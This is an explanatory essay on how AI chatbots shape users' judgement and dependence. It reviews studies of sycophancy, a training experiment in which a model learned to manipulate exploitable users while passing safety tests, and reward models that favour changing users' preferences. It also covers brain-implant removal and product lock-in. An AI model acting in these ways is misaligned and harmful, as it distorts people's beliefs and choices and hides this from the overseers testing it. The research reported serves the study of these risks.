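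Experimental evidence suggests that even one conversation with an AI can affect a person's judgement and their wish to come back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and the rest to one that disapproved. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

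The study had no neutral AI for comparison, so part of the gap may exist because the disapproving version made people more apologetic and less keen to return. But the sycophantic version was realistic, in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 such models posts by people whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

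Knowing that the advice comes from a machine may not help much. In another of these experiments, 801 people read a reply to an imagined conflict. Those told that an AI had written it trusted it less than those told that a person had, but it affected their judgement just as much.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who suspects that a chatbot is sycophantic but doesn't know how sycophantic it is. Some of these users still become confident in something false, though much less often than users who suspect nothing. They quickly spot a chatbot that flatters too much and become sceptical of it, so a moderately sycophantic chatbot may be more dangerous than an extremely sycophantic one.

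People may also take on an AI's opinions while writing with it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote with language models that favoured a particular opinion. This shifted the opinions expressed in the texts, and the title of their paper, *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, claims an effect on the writers' own views too. Someone who accepts a slanted sentence to save time may still disagree with it, but someone whose views have changed will bring the new views to later decisions.

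AI can also strengthen a preference it learned from people and pass it back to them. Suppose translators slightly prefer formal wording, and an AI trained on their work prefers it more strongly. Translators who use the AI begin to find ordinary wording sloppy, and the next AI learns from what they write. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Glickman and Sharot (2025) on feedback loops in which AI entrenches people's biases, partly because they don't realize how much it can influence them. Opinions about AI itself could be reinforced in the same way, though that is a guess.

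### Fewer people to ask

Friends and family can interrupt such a loop. A friend might notice that the translator now opens the app before every decision, but only if she still discusses her decisions with that friend.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether a sycophantic AI displaces these other advisers. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. All three AIs ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

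People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The sycophantic AI didn't make people more certain of their views, so the main reason seems to be that they felt understood by it. People who used it were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

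These effects are small. The shift in preference appeared early and then persisted, so there is little sign that it would keep growing. People spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect might be weaker in ordinary use. But the study compared one AI with another, so it could not detect any effect the two AIs shared. The month-long ChatGPT study, in which people who discussed personal topics came to prefer AI support, suggests that there may be a shared effect.

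In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### What training for approval rewards

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring the model's replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some of the scores reflect what people like, so if people like agreement, the model learns to agree, even if no one intended it.

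OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the ordinary tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

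User approval was a poor test here because the model's fault was being too good at winning approval. A model can win approval by doing what people already like, which is mostly what sycophancy is, but it could also do so by changing what they like.

### When the AI can change what the user wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this second possibility mathematically. Standard training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the person's state of mind, θ, change over time. It includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, or anything else that affects how they judge what the AI does. If a is the AI's action and r is the person's rating of it, a system trained to collect as much approval as possible maximizes

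r(a₁, judged by θ₁) + r(a₂, judged by θ₂) + …

The AI's first action, a₁, can affect the state of mind θ₂ that judges the second.

In an invented two-step example, an AI can either coach a translator while she writes her own drafts or take over the drafting. At first she rates a week of coaching at 6 and a week of taking over at 5, because she values her independence. But if the AI takes over for a week, her preferences change, and from then on she would rate taking over at 9 and coaching at 3.

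| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total as rated at the time | Total by her original standards | Total by her new standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coaches her | 6 | 6 | **12** | 12 | 6 |
| AI takes over | 5 | 9 | **14** | 10 | 18 |

A system rewarded for her weekly ratings will take over, because doing so lowers her rating by one point in the first week but raises it by three in the second, for a total of 14 instead of 12. This outcome is worse by her original standards, but by the second week she no longer holds them and is sincerely pleased.

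In a starker example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two theories and are positive in total from the third onward. A system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

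Always using the person's original standards would prevent this for the translator if the company records her standards before she changes. If it records them afterwards, the system will act to keep her as she is, even if she later begins to miss writing her own drafts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Judging everything by the person's final standards is worse. The translator's AI would then get 18 for taking over and only 12 for coaching, since coaching leaves her original standards in place. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings is closest to using final standards, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

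Another idea is to make the system short-sighted. If it optimized only for this week's rating, it would coach the translator, because 6 is more than 5. But a system that ignores the future will also choose a misleading headline, which gets a click today and loses trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Their strictest rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI, so in Bob's case the AI does nothing.

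Good and bad influence can have the same mathematical description. Bob's numbers would also fit someone who hates running, is talked into one run and then loves it. Most people would be glad of that influence, so the objection to converting Bob must rest on something other than the numbers. The numbers also don't determine whether the translator's new preferences count as her own.

### Models that learned whom to influence

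The mathematics shows what behaviour training could reward, but not whether a model would learn it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In the first experiments, all of these users rewarded bad behaviour, such as encouraging someone to give in to the temptation to take drugs. The model learned to behave this way within a few rounds of training.

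The researchers then made only some of the users exploitable, giving them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no problem.

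In one test setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and give better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. This comes close to Carroll's idea, because the model gained approval by changing the person who gave it. But Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up was unrealistic, and the conversations had at most two rounds. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to exploit people who are already dependent, but it doesn't show a model making anyone dependent over months.

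Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although the model then did better on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Their team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A lost skill counts only if the person needed it to avoid one of these failures, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

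It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic gives the severe rates in round numbers.

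| | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Potential to distort** | | |
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| **Amplifying factors** | | |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 300 |
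| Attachment | The user's sense of self is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe potential is rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

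Claude seldom pushed people into anything. Users asked what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. When beliefs were at risk, it was most often because Claude agreed with something the user already believed, such as a theory that colleagues were spying on them. Claude rarely made things up. When actions were at risk, Claude had most often written complete messages to partners or relatives, which users apparently sent unchanged.

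All four amplifying factors were associated with higher disempowerment potential, so people who seemed more reliant on Claude also tended to have riskier conversations with it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person seemed to have no working support from other people. This could be because AI had replaced their other advisers, or because they were already alone when they turned to Claude.

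### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

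The exception was users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, who still gave above-average ratings. This is the best evidence here that an AI's influence can keep a person from noticing it. Someone who regrets a message can blame the AI and use it less, but someone who has come to believe that their family is plotting against them will probably be grateful to the AI for telling them. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore get negative feedback about the regretted messages but positive feedback about the false beliefs.

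The ratings can't show that users liked these conversations because of the risky replies, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people would favour and is used to score replies in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Training with such a model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

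Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who choose to rate conversations may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

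The study measures the potential for harm, and proven harm is much harder to find. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of the main sample, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. The true figures could be higher, because people who regret something don't always come back to tell the chatbot. The researchers didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't tell whether someone talked to a friend the next day or slowly stopped trusting their own judgement. All the data came from one provider, whose own model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

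### When AI corrects beliefs or fails to change them

An AI that can talk people into false beliefs can also correct such beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An AI can also give people options they wouldn't otherwise have. Someone whose friends all work in one trade could ask it about others, and someone with a controlling partner might hear from it for the first time that the partner's behaviour isn't normal. In both cases the AI makes the person less dependent on the people around them, and possibly better able to judge the AI.

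People may trust an AI's advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Ratings of how convincing an AI is may therefore exaggerate its effect on what people do, at least when real money is involved. But this was a single decision, and an adviser someone has consulted for two years may have more influence.

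Some users notice the flattery and rely on the AI less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who felt manipulated, stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Many users thought companies had made it sycophantic on purpose to keep them engaged. Their comments don't show how common this reaction is, because users persuaded by the flattery are unlikely to complain about it.

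## When the AI becomes part of the person

So far the translator's AI has been a separate tool, however much it influences her. Some philosophers argue that a tool can become part of its user's mind. If they are right, taking the tool away is more like injuring someone than cancelling a subscription. There is little evidence about whether chatbots become part of their users' minds, but a few people with brain implants have described something close to it.

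### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed this idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook, so he looks up the address first. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he had the same belief before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

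Clark and Chalmers count only some useful objects as part of a mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, uses it whenever it is relevant, can find things in it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this condition was necessary.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. Nobody can think without a blood supply, for example, but that doesn't make the heart part of the mind. Otto's notebook may also be just something his brain relies on. A defender can answer that the notebook, unlike the heart, contains the information that explains why Otto walks to 53rd Street. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, favours treating the question as a matter of degree, though there is no agreed point at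 which a tool becomes part of its user. A tool is more integrated if it is reliable, trusted, adapted to that person and hard to replace, and if information passes quickly between the two.

Like Otto's notebook, a chatbot on a phone is always available and easy to consult. But Otto wrote the notebook himself, while a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen, and its provider can change it overnight. Becoming part of someone's mind also requires automatic trust, which is risky with an AI. If the translator checks every suggestion, the AI is only a tool. When she stops checking, it comes closer to being part of her mind, but its mistakes can also do her the most harm. A tool can therefore be part of someone's mind and still be bad for them. Cassinadri accepts this, and would protect the person's brain first and the device second if the device began to manipulate its user.

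Clark is more hopeful. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people have always built thinking systems that include things outside their heads, and that generative AI continues this habit. He points to evidence that human Go players made more original moves after AI programs had surpassed them. He also thinks people will need to get much better at judging when to trust an AI.

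### A warning before each seizure

The closest real case is an implant for people whose epilepsy didn't respond to medication. NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed it, and surgeons in Australia implanted it in 15 people. They laid electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest, which sent the recordings wirelessly to a hand-held device.

Every patient needed a separate prediction algorithm. The magazine feature *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how researchers made one for Rita Leggett, who had the operation at 49. In the first couple of months, the recordings mostly reflected her brain's reaction to the surgery. Computers then looked for patterns in her brain activity, and once they had recorded about half a dozen typical seizures, the researchers could adjust the algorithm to her. From then on, a red light on the hand-held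 device meant that a seizure was likely in about 15 minutes, which gave her time to take medication or get home to bed.

The implant recorded brain activity but did not stimulate the brain. Patients saw or heard its warnings, as they would a phone alert, and decided what to do. In this respect, it resembles an AI assistant more than many other implants do.

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 patients. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control, such as the confidence to play cricket without worrying about a seizure. Patient 4 ignored the signals and carried on as before. Patient 3 became depressed. She had long pretended her epilepsy didn't exist, and now the device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel sick all the time and not in control of what she did.

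The warnings may well have been correct. In the magazine feature, Hannah Galvin, another participant in the trial, says her light also flashed constantly. It was accurately predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She hated the device and was very relieved when surgeons removed it.

Patient 6 had the opposite experience. The device seemed "like an alien at first", but she got used to having it beside her day and night, and compared it to a teddy bear. Eventually, she said, "it was me, it became me". She could bake and shower safely and make plans without worrying about what might happen. She also felt that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues treat this as a possible sign that she overestimated her abilities, but they couldn't check because they had only her own account.

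Cassinadri compares these two women, whom he calls patients R and S. Both had the same device in constant contact with their brains, so close coupling alone can't explain why only R came to see it as part of herself. He suggests that R had accepted her epilepsy and S had not. But R, who is Patient 6 in the study by Gilbert and colleagues, told them that she had never liked her epilepsy and that it had caused her a lot of depression and anguish. A simpler explanation is that R got useful warnings now and then, while S got an almost constant alarm.

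### Losing the device

Cassinadri identifies Patient R as Rita Leggett, and Patient 6 is almost certainly Leggett too. She was the sixth and last participant Gilbert reached, and the magazine feature quotes her saying nearly the same words as Patient 6. Papers about "Patient 6", "Patient R" and Leggett can therefore be mistaken for evidence from several people.

Leggett lived with the implant for about three years. When the light came on she took her medication, and she had no seizures. NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the device and the trial, which meant nobody could help if the battery died, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Leggett's husband asked her neurologist whether he could do anything to stop the removal, and the team let her keep the implant as long as they could. After the operation she felt that she had left part of herself behind.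 She received no counselling, and she wept when a journalist asked her about the device more than six years later.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, report on interviews with one participant over six years. With the implant, she felt more able to act and decide. After it was removed, she described lasting trauma from losing these new abilities. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook believe this is the first reported case of its kind. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, also identify this participant as Leggett.

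But Leggett kept some of what she had gained. Cassinadri writes that her seizures came back after the removal, but according to the magazine feature, she was free of them by 2020. Before the implant, she had often been too foggy from one seizure to notice signs of the next, but now she takes a pill when she gets a certain odd feeling. Using the device seems to have helped her learn to recognize warning signs herself, the opposite of deskilling. She still missed it and said she would love to have another, so her grief was probably about more than the seizures.

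Leggett's case shows that a person can come to feel that a predictive device is part of her and still mourn it years later, but one case can't show how often this happens. The device worked very well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial, and she was one of the three. Gilbert has also noticed in several trials that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who had poor results, so interviews may overrepresent people who liked their implants. Leggett first spoke to him two years after the removal, when the loss may already have affected her memories of living with the device.

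Her case also doesn't show whether the device was part of her mind. Cassinadri and Ienca conclude that removing it violated her rights whether she lost part of herself or an essential support for abilities that were in her brain. If they are right, the harm depends less on whether the device was part of her mind than on what she could no longer do and how much she suffered.

### Agreeing to a loss in advance

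People who join trials of brain implants often agree to have the device removed when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, question how much weight this agreement should have years later. They draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014).

Paul asks readers to imagine a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it's wonderful, but they now have a vampire's tastes. Nobody can know what it's like without trying it, and trying it may change what a person wants. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a first child, are like this. People normally make a big decision by imagining how they would feel about each outcome. That doesn't work for these choices, because people can't properly imagine one of the outcomes, and experiencing it may change how they feel.

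In Zhao and Lin's version, a woman agrees to have an implant removed before she knows what living with it is like. The implant then changes what she can do and how she sees herself. If the researchers hold her to the agreement, they may harm her in a way she couldn't fully appreciate when she signed. She could validly agree to the surgery, the research and even the planned end of the trial, but Zhao and Lin argue that her consent doesn't settle whether surgeons may remove the implant after it has become part of her life.

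Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine users of brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands for a computer or machine. One user, who used to say that she moved the robotic arm, began to say that she had moved her arm. Another got cross with themselves rather than the machine after a wrong command. In a different study, people who were considering such a device talked about independence and privacy, but none expected it to feel like part of them.

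Zhao and Lin argue that doctors normally follow what a competent patient wants now, even if she once signed something different. This is their answer to the objection that people can bind their future selves, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. A change of mind after months with an implant isn't in itself a sign that the patient has lost her judgement.

That seems right, but while she now knows what life with the implant is like, she doesn't know what life will be like after losing it. Galvin was relieved, and Leggett grieved but found she could manage her epilepsy another way. If having an implant is a transformative experience, losing one may be as well. Her doctors still shouldn't overrule her, but she could be wrong about how bad the loss would be.

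### Treatments that also change people

Paul's account fits many treatments that don't involve implants. Zhao and Lin mention mastectomy, organ transplants and psychiatric treatment, and agree that a transformative experience alone doesn't make implants special. They think implants differ because of a combination of features: the device connects directly to the brain, the person comes to depend on it and feels that it is part of them, and removing it would take away part of their ability to act.

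Suppose a man joins a one-year trial of a new antidepressant and agrees to stop at the end, before he knows what it's like not to be depressed. A year later he feels like himself for the first time since his teens, and the company asks him to stop. His earlier consent is open to much the same doubt as the implant patient's, even though he has no device in his head. The clearest difference is that the company can end his treatment by no longer supplying the drug, while ending hers requires an operation, which she has the right to refuse whether or not the implant feels like part of her.

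Deep brain stimulation is another useful test. Electrodes inside the brain deliver electrical pulses, most often to control the symptoms of movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Many of these patients presumably give the device little thought on an ordinary day, but they may still depend on it completely. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a few people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died when they lost their stimulation. Someone can therefore need an implant badly without feeling that it is part of them. Zhao and Lin's proposals would cover such a patient, because they count practical dependence as a sufficient reason to review a planned removal. Their explanation of what makes implants special fits this patient less well, because it relies partly on the feeling that the implant is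 part of the person.

Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on removing neural implants. Of these, 83 mentioned medical complications and only seven discussed identity. Most removals probably raise no question about the self, but these figures are weak evidence that such questions are rare, because two-thirds of the publications concerned deep brain stimulation and only seven concerned brain-computer interfaces. Many also relied on past medical records, which seldom show whether a patient felt that a device was part of them.

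Even when patients say they have changed, the implant may not be the direct cause. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) studied 18 people who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder in *Becoming more oneself?*. They point out that such patients often have therapy and medication too, and that recovery can change their social life and daily routine. Leggett may likewise have felt like a new person because she was free of seizures, in which case an effective drug might have done the same.

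### Who would maintain the implant

Zhao and Lin propose three reforms. Researchers would ask participants about removal again at several points, such as when they can use the device reliably, when it has changed their daily life, and when the trial is about to end. An ethics committee would keep reviewing each person's dependence on the device, which Zhao and Lin estimate would add three or four reviews over several years. Participants could also leave the study without having to give up the implant.

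Zhao and Lin also set out a procedure for deciding whether to remove a device. If someone depends on the device or feels that it is part of them, the committee asks whether keeping it is safe, what the person wants, and whether anyone can maintain it. If the answers support keeping it, the person keeps it. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that an old implant can cause infections, make it harder to fit a better one later, or deepen an unhealthy dependence.

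These reforms probably wouldn't have saved Leggett's implant. She had told everyone what she wanted, but there was no longer a company to maintain it. Under Zhao and Lin's procedure, surgeons would probably still have removed it, although she would have had psychological support. The patient's consent matters most when whoever could keep the device running would prefer not to.

Cassinadri and Ienca explain that the companies and researchers behind a trial have no legal duty to maintain an implant unless the trial agreement requires it, which it usually doesn't. Health insurers can refuse to pay because the device is still experimental, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. BMJ's *Mind for Sale* (2025) reports that 44 patients wanted to keep their stimulators at the end of BROADEN, a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression. The Chinese province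 of Hubei has a standard fee of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain-computer interface. Zhao and Lin worry that this could make removal the default, because there is no matching provision for keeping one.

Developers disagree about how much they owe participants. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer describes the shock and loss felt by a paralysed person who had to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton after long training. Another had written continued access into the trial's plans. A third called it a grey area, since researchers tell participants many times that they may not benefit, and they still agree to take part. That is a fair point about what companies promised, but if Zhao and Lin are right, repeating the warning doesn't solve the problem, because participants can't fully understand what they might lose until they have it.

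The magazine feature also describes a woman in the BROADEN trial who became suicidal after getting her implant. Her doctors wanted to remove it, but she refused because she thought it might still help her. The doctors said she wasn't competent to decide, although her long emails to Gilbert seemed rational to him. If the implant had affected her judgement, her wish to keep it was a poor guide to her interests. But if doctors could treat the wish itself as proof of bad judgement, no patient could successfully refuse removal.

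### Implants in 2026

In March 2026, China approved NEO, a system developed at Tsinghua University to help people with paralysed hands. Zhao and Lin describe it as the world's first invasive brain-computer interface approved for clinical use. Its electrodes sit outside the brain's protective membrane, so the surgery is less invasive than placing them in brain tissue. China's guidelines cover consent before implantation and the right to withdraw from research, but not what should happen if someone who has come to depend on an implant wants to keep it.

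Elsewhere, people still get such devices mainly through trials, though Battelle's *What It's Like to Live With an Experimental Brain Implant* (2026) reports that several companies are trying to bring them into ordinary medical care. In October 2025, the first British patient to receive an implant from Elon Musk's Neuralink could move a computer cursor by thought the day after surgery, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* (2025). *Living life through a brain-computer interface* describes Casey, who lost his speech to the paralysing disease ALS and has used an implant almost every day for nearly two years to turn his attempts to speak into words.

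Some brain implants already work with language models. Brain signals are noisy, so speech systems often use a language model to work out which words the person most likely meant. The implant company Synchron announced in 2024 that it had added ChatGPT to its system, so that users can choose from suggested replies instead of spelling out each one.

When a language model only resolves an unclear word, it helps people say what they were already trying to say. Suggested replies have more influence on what they say. Spelling out a sentence with an implant can be slow and tiring, so a user may often settle for a suggestion that is close enough. The user's friends may then be unable to tell which words were the user's own choice, and after a few years the user may not be sure either. The provider could also change the model without touching the implant, and the user would sound different the next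 day.

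## Product features that make leaving harder

The translator could cancel her AI subscription in a minute, without the surgery it takes to give up a brain implant. The following weeks would be harder, because so much of her work is set up for one product. Economists use the term "switching costs" for what a customer loses by changing products. Some come with any useful product, while others exist because a company wants to keep its customers.

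### Low prices first, high prices later

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) says a customer faces a switching cost when they have made an investment that works only with their current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. Examples include the time it takes to open a new bank account or learn a new computer program. Sellers can exploit this by charging little at first and more once customers are stuck, which Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

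Suppose two companies offer the translator equally good AIs, and serving her costs either company $100 a year. If she could switch freely, competition would keep the price near $100. But if switching after a year would take time she values at $60, her provider can charge her almost $160 in the second year, because moving to a rival that charges $100 would save her less than $60. Both companies can foresee that $60 of profit, so they may compete for it by charging as little as $40 in the first year.

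| | No switching cost | $60 switching cost, strong competition for new users | $60 switching cost, weak competition for new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $100 | $40 | $80 |
| Second year | $100 | $160 | $160 |
| **Total** | **$200** | **$200** | **$240** |

When competition is strong, the early discount fully repays her for the later overcharge. Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that this competition can be even fiercer than the ordinary kind. But in most of the models Klemperer reviews, switching costs raise companies' profits and leave society worse off, partly because companies concentrate on the customers they already have. In 2005 he found little convincing evidence of this from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments gave similar results.

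Switching costs can also protect a worse product. If the rival improved its AI until it was worth $40 a year more to her, her provider could still keep her by cutting its price to just under $120, which is almost $20 above cost.

A company that has to charge new and old customers the same price can't follow this pattern exactly. It must choose between a high price that earns more from existing customers and a low price that attracts new customers. Companies with many customers tend to choose the high price, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. This lets newcomers undercut them, so large companies tend to lose market share.

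### When early choices decide later ones

Path dependence can instead make a leading product grow. Klemperer cites the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1989 work on markets in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Such a market is unstable at first, and a few early choices, perhaps made by accident, can tip it towards one product. Later customers choose that product because so many others already have it, even if a better one appears.

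The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists kept using although some economists think a later layout, Dvorak, was better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute that history and doubt that such effects matter much in general. Klemperer considers their general doubt a minority view. He also argues that the market never properly tested whether a better keyboard was worth waiting for, since nothing could have persuaded early typists to wait.

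Arthur's argument probably applies less to chatbots than to keyboards or telephones, because people mostly use chatbots alone. But something similar can happen to one person. Suppose the translator picked her AI because it had a free trial in the week a big job arrived. Every document she gave it afterwards made it a little more useful to her, and after two years it may be her best choice even if it was worse than its rivals at the start.

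### What builds up in an AI account

The most obvious thing that builds up with use is memory, the facts and preferences an assistant keeps from earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no effect on how much people enjoyed their conversations, but it can still make an assistant more convenient than a new one. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, found that a new AI usually needs a lot of input before it gives the answers he wants. But he also found that too much memory can make a chatbot worse, so for some people a fresh start may be an improvement.

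Prompts and workflows are easier to move. A translator who has spent months refining her instructions for legal contracts can paste them into another chatbot, though she may have to adjust them. United Nations University calls prompts and results valuable assets and describes people who routinely carry them from one model to another.

Agents, which carry out tasks on the user's behalf, are harder to replace. OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in December 2026, and Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. If the translator had an agent that answered routine emails, paid for her software and arranged her deadlines, then to replace it she would have to reconnect her email, calendar and payment accounts and decide what the new agent may do without asking. She would also have to cancel the old agent's permissions, or both might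 reply to the same client.

*The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), by the Data Transfer Initiative (a non-profit that helps people move their data between services), explains why an agent is harder to move than a chat history, which is a simple list of messages. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", which includes its memory, its tools, the user's files and the limits on what it may do. Most of what makes an agent personal is in the harness, and it is often unclear where a company stores each part.

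### What people can take with them in late 2026

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta also accept chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of another chatbot's memory. Google was still promoting its import tool in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

To transfer memory from ChatGPT to Claude, the user copies a prompt from Claude into ChatGPT and then copies the answer back into Claude, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. The old AI therefore writes the summary. It might omit something important, and a user who has forgotten what they once told it may not notice. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says the import takes less than a minute and makes a first conversation feel like the hundredth,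 which seems optimistic for a page or two of text.

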